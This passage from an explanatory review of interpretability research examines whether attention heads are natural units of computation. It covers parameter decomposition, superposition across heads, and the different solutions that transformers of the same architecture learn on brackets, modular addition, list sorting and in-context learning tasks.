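He and colleagues calculated how much each original head contributes to each small head's output, then counted how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of that output. In Pythia-160M, about half of the small heads needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. This would mean that about half of the small heads span several original heads, but the paper's main text puts the share at about 25%. The higher figure comes from the appendix, which describes how the researchers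 counted, so it is easier to interpret.

Both figures depend on the threshold. If the original heads contribute 88%, 8% and 4%, the unit counts as spanning two heads, even though one contributes far more than the other. With a threshold of 85%, the same unit would belong to a single head.

One of the small heads performs induction only for the word "you", after words such as "thank" or "with". Two original heads in the same layer contribute to it almost equally. He and colleagues found with path patching that both are among the model's most important induction heads. But one scored 4.00 for induction overall, the highest in the model, and the other scored 0.62. The next-highest score was 0.89. A narrow version of induction can therefore draw almost equally on two heads even though one of them dominates induction in general.

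The small heads are not fully independent. He and colleagues found that they needed wide queries and keys to reproduce the layer. Giving thousands of heads their own would take many more parameters, so in Pythia each group of 64 heads shares the same query and key matrices. The researchers acknowledge that such a group is almost an ordinary head, except that only some of its 64 output directions are active at a time. They treat the directions as separate heads because the directions often have different functions. Most of the small heads were inactive. In one set of tests, the replacement left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained.

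### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues don't train a replacement for the layer. They write each weight matrix of the original model as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part multiplies the vector $u_c$ by the dot product of $v_c$ with the residual stream, so it responds to one direction and writes in one direction. A matrix can be split into more parts than it has rows or columns. The method used about 10,000 parts to describe a language model with four layers of six heads each, and an average of 205 parts mattered at any one position.

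The query matrices of a layer's six heads form one large matrix, so the output of a query part consists of six blocks, one for each head. Training can fill a single block, all six or any number in between. Key parts have the same structure. With $u_q^h$ and $u_k^h$ for the blocks that belong to head $h$, a query part and a key part together contribute

$$(v_q \cdot x_i)\,(v_k \cdot x_j)\;\big(u_q^h\big)^\top R_{j-i}\, u_k^h$$

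to that head's attention score. The first two factors are the same for all heads. The third depends on the head and, because the model uses rotary encoding, on the distance between the tokens.

Suppose the first two factors are 2 and 3, and two heads have the following invented values for the third.

| | Factor at distance 1 | Contribution to score | Factor at distance 10 | Contribution to score |
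|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Both heads attend more to nearby tokens, and head A does so more strongly than head B. A researcher who studied them separately would find two previous-token heads of different strength, although both depend on the same two parts.

### Why the ablations are adversarial

Many sets of rank-one parts add up to the same matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues need a way to choose among them. They train a second network to estimate which parts the model needs at each position, and penalise that network for marking many as necessary. The model's output must also stay nearly the same when they ablate the other parts.

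Ablating all the other parts at once would be too easy a test. Suppose two parts write 3 and −3 in the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unnecessary, but removing only one leaves the other uncancelled. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when any combination of unnecessary parts is fully or partially removed. They can't try every combination, so they test random ones and search for the most damaging ones, which makes the ablation adversarial.

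Keeping a few parts of a model and removing all the others can give a very different result from removing only some of the others. After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers kept just six parts, the probability rose to 0.895, so these six appear to explain the prediction. But when they kept the six and removed only some of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005 in the worst case they found. For a set of 150 parts, the worst case they found in the same kind of test was 0.443.

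The full decomposition is only moderately robust. After a 20-step search for a damaging combination, its predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83, on a measure that is zero for identical predictions. After 320 steps, the difference was 40.2. It may be unreasonable to require complete robustness, because a search can exploit small random effects of parts that the model does not use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

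### Previous-token attention in several heads

In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, more than any other head does, though several others also give it substantial attention. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one query part and one key part, both of which matter on more than 96% of tokens. Both parts have their largest weights in the head that attends most to the previous token, but they also have substantial weights in other heads.

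Bushnaq and colleagues describe non-zero weights in many heads as only "weak evidence" that a computation spans them. A query part can have a large block in a head without affecting its attention, for example when none of the head's key parts match it. In further tests across several heads, the pair of query and key parts raised the scores of nearby tokens and barely changed or lowered those of more distant tokens. When the researchers ablated query parts one at a time, only removing the pair's query part greatly reduced average attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores of example texts eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

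The same query part also works with a key part that responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the last such boundary, again in most heads, though some attend to nearby boundaries and one to boundaries much further back. The heads therefore share at least two functions, as in superposition, rather than only one. However, Bushnaq and colleagues did not show that the layer has more functions than heads.

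Heads that attend to the same tokens may still carry different information. The researchers compared what the layer's OV circuits read and found that most heads overlap little, about as much as random matrices do or slightly less. They consider this weak evidence that the heads divide the content among themselves.

Other functions in the same layer are concentrated in fewer heads. One query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and works with key parts for "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", although they also link verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Nearly all of this happens in two heads, mostly in one. Because the method can find functions that stay within one or two heads, its evidence that other functions are spread across more heads is more credible.

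### How much sharing the evidence supports

All three methods favour descriptions in which few pieces are active at once. If two heads are usually active on the same texts, describing them as one piece reduces the number of active pieces, even if each head does something different. This could make functions appear to span more heads than they do.

The effect matters most for the previous-token example, because its parts are active almost everywhere. Using a separate query part for each of the six heads would require six active parts at nearly every position instead of one, so the penalty strongly favours a single part that spans all six. A rank-one part can only span heads that respond to the same direction in the residual stream, so the result does show that the six heads share this direction. But they could each use it independently, because with rotary encoding, a component that is present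 at every position is enough to make a head attend by distance.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider their measures of simplicity only proxies and see no reason to think they are the best ones. Jermyn and colleagues, like He and colleagues, instead assume that each unit moves information along one direction. A function that moves information along many directions then appears as many units, each of which may involve a slightly different set of heads, so comparing He and colleagues' percentages with the results of the other methods is risky.

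The models are also small. He et al. applied their method to a model with 8 billion parameters, but they counted the units that span several heads in one with 160 million. The model that Bushnaq et al. decomposed has 67 million. Larger models have more heads but also learn more functions, so it isn't clear whether their functions would share heads more or less.

Despite these problems, heads probably do share functions. The three methods make different assumptions, and each finds units that involve several heads. The strongest single result is the ablation of the previous-token query part, because it changes the original model and affects several heads in the predicted way. The evidence for strict superposition, meaning more functions than heads, is weaker because it depends on how researchers count functions.

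### Whether to keep the head as a unit

Bushnaq and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey, argue that the parts designers build into a network, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, "don't always map to individual, interpretable computations". Training rewards only the model's predictions, so it doesn't favor keeping a function inside one head when spreading it across several works as well. In toy models with known mechanisms, parameter decomposition can recover mechanisms that don't line up with single heads or layers.

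The case for keeping heads is strongest for routing, since each head has its own softmax. In He and colleagues' experiments, the replacement layers became much worse when they had fewer separate sets of query and key matrices than the original layer had heads, or when their queries and keys were narrower than the original ones. When the researchers reused the original query and key matrices without further training, the unexplained variance rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. The original heads' ways of choosing where to attend were therefore nearly as useful to the replacement as newly learned ones.

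Attempts to break a head's routing into simpler parts have had limited success. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of query and key features, each matching along a single direction, but couldn't do so accurately with a reasonably small number of active pairs. About a thousand pairs for induction, including matches on surnames and on syllables that begin with C or K, contributed nearly all of what the reconstruction captured. The other pairs contributed almost nothing, however many the researchers added.

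Heads are also practical to study, because researchers can find and remove them without training another model or deciding what counts as simple. For induction and previous-token attention, starting with single heads leads researchers to the right part of the network. But removing the clearest previous-token head would also disrupt that head's attention to punctuation, and neighbouring heads would still attend to the previous token. Removing the shared query part would weaken both behaviours in several heads at once. To separate the two behaviours, a researcher would have to remove the interaction between the query part and one key part, which ablating whole heads cannot do.

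## One architecture, several learned solutions

The strongest version of the architectural explanation would claim that a transformer's design and task together determine what its heads learn. Two models with the same number of layers and heads that perform a task equally well would then contain the same mechanism. Researchers have tested this on tasks small enough that they know what a correct solution must compute.

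### Balanced brackets

In a text made of several types of brackets, such as "( [ ] )", every closing bracket has to match the most recent unmatched open bracket. The textbook method keeps the unmatched brackets in a stack, with the most recent on top. A head could do the same by attending to that top bracket, and earlier researchers had seen such stack-like patterns in trained transformers. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether the task requires these patterns.

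They analysed a two-layer transformer whose first layer has already worked out each bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, a head adds up information from the whole text, and layer normalisation rescales the result. Now insert the same matched pair, such as "[ ]", into a text $\beta$ times. The correct continuation stays the same, because every inserted bracket has its partner. Write $v$ for what the original text contributes to the head's output and $u$ for what each pair adds. After rescaling, the output is

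$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\lVert v + \beta u \rVert}$$

Suppose $v$ is (1, 0) when the last unmatched bracket is round and (0, 1) when it is square, and $u$ is (0.1, 0.1). After 100 pairs, the two outputs are (0.74, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.74), and with more pairs they become indistinguishable. A model that predicts correctly at every length therefore needs $u = 0$, so what the head takes from an open bracket must cancel what it takes from its closing bracket.

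Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition, and many attention patterns satisfy it. A head can even attend equally to every position if each open bracket adds a vector and its partner subtracts the same vector. After "( [ ]", only the vector for "(" remains, and an MLP layer can compute the answer from it. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with uniform attention can generate bracket texts of any length. The models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy.

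The proof shows which solutions exist, but training could still tend to produce stack-like ones. To check, the researchers trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on texts of fewer than 28 brackets. All predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns were mostly not stack-like and differed between random starts. Over 40 starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on a test text was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

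The difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth. Constraining the model can therefore make solutions much more alike, but models with other codes or learning rates still learned visibly different patterns.

Some of the variety may come from models that learned the rule only approximately, since accuracy dropped on texts of 400 to 500 brackets. Among the models with a fixed first layer, those closer to balance did better on these long texts. Models came closer to balance and were more accurate when training penalized changes in prediction caused by matched pairs at the start of a text.

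Wen and colleagues also proved that a single weight matrix can be uninformative. A large enough transformer with random weights can be made to approximate any given smaller transformer by setting some of its weights to zero. Two models made this way can compute different functions and still share one chosen matrix. The proof concerns constructed models, so a matrix in a trained model may well be more informative. Wen and colleagues object to studying parts in isolation, and they do not extend that objection to research that traces whole circuits.

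### Independent hidden factors

The bracket models had one head per layer. With several heads, training can also divide the same computation among them in different ways. Nobody knows the true computation in a language model, so the 2026 paper *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* used artificial sequences for which theory specifies the correct computation.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies transformers trained on sequences that several hidden processes, called factors, generate together. To predict the next token, a model has to keep track of every factor's state. The paper reports that transformers store information about each factor in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. These subspaces overlap almost completely before training and separate during it, even when the factors influence one another in a chain.

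The task doesn't require each factor to have its own heads as well, though that would be natural. The layer adds its heads' outputs, so only their total contribution to each factor's subspace matters. In the invented example below, the heads attend by position, and any leftover attention goes to a start marker with a value of zero.

| | Attention to the previous token | Attention to the token before it | Strength for factor 1 | Strength for factor 2 |
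|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1, head A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution 1, head B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Solution 2, head A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Solution 2, head B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In both solutions, factor 1 receives 0.6 from the previous token and 0.2 from the one before it, while factor 2 receives 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. The heads in solution 2 have tidier attention patterns, but each head contributes to both factors.

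The study introduces effective subspace attention, a measure that combines the heads' attention weights with what their OV circuits write into one factor's subspace. In the example, a measure of this kind would give the same numbers for both solutions. In trained models, it recovered the contributions that theory predicts, even where individual attention patterns made no sense.

The study found that some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the generating process (the eigenvalues that govern how the influence of earlier tokens fades). Heads can therefore share work even without the shortage of heads that defines attention superposition. Applying the measure to a language model would be harder, because researchers would first have to find the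 relevant subspaces.

### Clocks and pizzas

Models that divide work differently may still follow the same procedure. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Networks trained to do this seemed to learn different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, but seemed to use the circle in two ways.

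The "clock" method adds the two angles, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$. This requires products, as in

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

Attention can supply products because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. The "pizza" method averages the two points on the circle instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b \\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2} \\ \sin\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

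The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. It can do this with absolute values, which MLP layers compute easily.

On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock method adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 15°, on the line for a sum of 1, at 0.26 of the radius. For numbers exactly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, so the method gives the same result for 2 and 8 even though their sum is different. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

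They kept the task fixed and varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. For an attention pattern $A$ and a matrix $J$ of ones, the network used

$$A' = \alpha A + (1 - \alpha) J$$

At $\alpha = 0$, attention is constant, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is ordinary attention. In one-layer networks of width 128, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as $\alpha$ increased, and in wider networks it changed at a higher $\alpha$. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, where each weight is still a single number. Every network in this comparison answered all held-out sums correctly, so accuracy would not have shown which algorithm a network had learned.

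The comparison includes only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how those networks work for future research.

### Whether the two methods differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) that ordinary and constant attention lead to the same algorithm. They examined the MLP layer's input from attention, grouping all the neurons that use the same circle. The clock method would place these inputs on a circle, with one position for each sum, while the pizza method would fill a disc. They found the disc in both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both cases, two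 dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. The two attention designs also differed only slightly in statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

The representation did change when an MLP without attention received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. It formed a four-dimensional torus, the shape that results from keeping two circles separate. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both in one family. They argue that the important design choice is whether the network adds the embeddings before its first nonlinear step.

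*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a common procedure, at a more abstract level, in both a clock and a pizza network. The remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together identify any whole number from 0 to 11, although neither is enough alone. In a similar but approximate way, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together single one out.

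These results weaken the case for two separate algorithms, but the networks are not identical. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention example, but much less in their ordinary transformer. Whether such differences amount to two algorithms depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

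The coordinates researchers use to analyze networks can make them look different. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, unlike those trained on modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to how researchers had ordered the numbers. Discrete logarithms turn modular multiplication into addition, just as ordinary logarithms do for ordinary multiplication.

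### How two heads divide a list

Transformers with the same architecture can divide work among their heads differently depending on the training data. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers with two heads and no MLP layers to sort lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The input contains the unsorted list followed by the part sorted so far. At each step, the model attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copies it.

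The researchers varied the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. When the average gap was about 4.7, the two heads first handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later in training, they handled separate ranges.

Suppose the current number is 10 and the next two are 12 and 15. A head has to attend more to 12 than to 15, so its attention scores should fall as the numbers get larger. The difference between the two scores is the slope of this decline multiplied by the gap of 3, so a smaller gap needs a steeper slope to produce the same difference. A head can use a steeper slope if each range it covers is short, because the scores then fall over a shorter interval. This fits the experiments, where the ranges became shorter as the average gap shrank, and the slope multiplied by the average gap stayed nearly constant.

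When Urdshals and Urdshals removed many lists with wide gaps, lowering the average gap to about 2.2, the model first split the numbers between two heads. Later, one head took over all the copying, and the other began to lower the scores of the numbers that the first head copied, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 do. Ablating the suppressing head in the sorting model left accuracy unchanged but made the model slightly less confident, so the head seems to make only a fine adjustment.

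Among datasets with similar average gaps, the solution also depended on the spread of the gaps. With a small spread, the model almost switched off one head. A larger spread led to suppression, and the largest led to splitting. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that a second head isn't useful enough on lists with little variation, so weight decay shrinks it. Splitting also occurred without weight decay, but it was weaker and noisier. In models with three or four heads, two still split the numbers, while the others copied or suppressed across the whole range.

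The final solution also depended on the order of the training data. A model that had learned to split the numbers switched to suppression after further training on lists with narrow gaps. But a model that had learned suppression kept it after further training on the original lists. So two models with the same architecture and the same current data can use different solutions because of their earlier training.

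### When a learned strategy fades

A model can change its solution even when the architecture and data stay the same. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each input shows two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third image whose label the model must give. One of the first two images always belongs to the same class as the third, and every class keeps its label throughout training. The model can therefore copy the label from the matching example or memorise each class's label.

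The model first learned to use the matching example, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. After much longer training, it had switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it had stored which label belonged to the third character and looked for that label in the input, whichever image the label followed. To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two examples. A model using the first strategy gives the swapped label, while one using the hybrid gives the label from training. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the model used both strategies and gradually relied more on the hybrid.

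Almost all the change was in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, its behaviour hardly changed, as long as the induction circuit had already formed. The same second-layer heads therefore served both strategies in turn.

Sharing these heads seems to help the first strategy develop. When Singh and colleagues trained a new model on data where only learning from the input works, progress stalled for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second-layer weights from the finished hybrid. They summarise the relationship in a small model with the loss

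$$\big(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second-layer parts. The vectors $a$ and $d$ stand for the first-layer parts, $a$ for learning from the input and $d$ for the hybrid. Stars mark the correct values. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying the vectors' entries in every combination, so each strategy needs all three of its parts. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, and when $\mu$ is positive, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero. In simulations, $a$ had 20 entries and $d$ had 160, so $a$ was faster to learn. It rose first and later fell back to zero as $d$ replaced it.

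If $\mu$ is zero, the two strategies end up equally good, and the model keeps the one it learns faster. This suggested that learning from the input would last if it became as accurate as the hybrid. In the original data, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character, which makes the match harder to find. When Singh and colleagues changed only the data, using the identical image instead, the model kept learning from the input. A 12-layer transformer with MLP layers also showed no sign of a later decline after the same change.

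The effect of training length can also depend on the design. Some models fit their training examples long before they can handle new ones, a delay known as grokking. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, from 2026, compares transformers that apply layer normalisation in different places. The position strongly affected the length of the delay, and the paper attributes this to how the position influences shortcut learning and how widely models spread their attention. Two designs trained for equally long could therefore rely on different solutions, even if both would eventually generalise.

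### Solutions that recur

Many mechanisms nevertheless recur. Induction heads, for example, formed in every model that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues and Xu followed through training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) makes the broader claim that findings about circuits hold as models train and grow.

In 2026, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* measured how similar the heads in each layer were across models trained from different random starts. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and the differences there were larger in deeper models. In deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model than other heads in the same layer. The residual stream was comparatively stable. This could be because training constrains the sum of the heads' outputs more tightly than how the heads divide the work, but the comparison doesn't test that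 explanation.

Recurrence alone also doesn't show that the architecture is responsible, because most language models learn from similar text. The Mamba and Pythia models had different architectures but learned similar features from the same training dataset, which suggests that much of what recurs comes from the data. The training method matters too, since weight decay made heads substantially more similar across random starts in the stability study.
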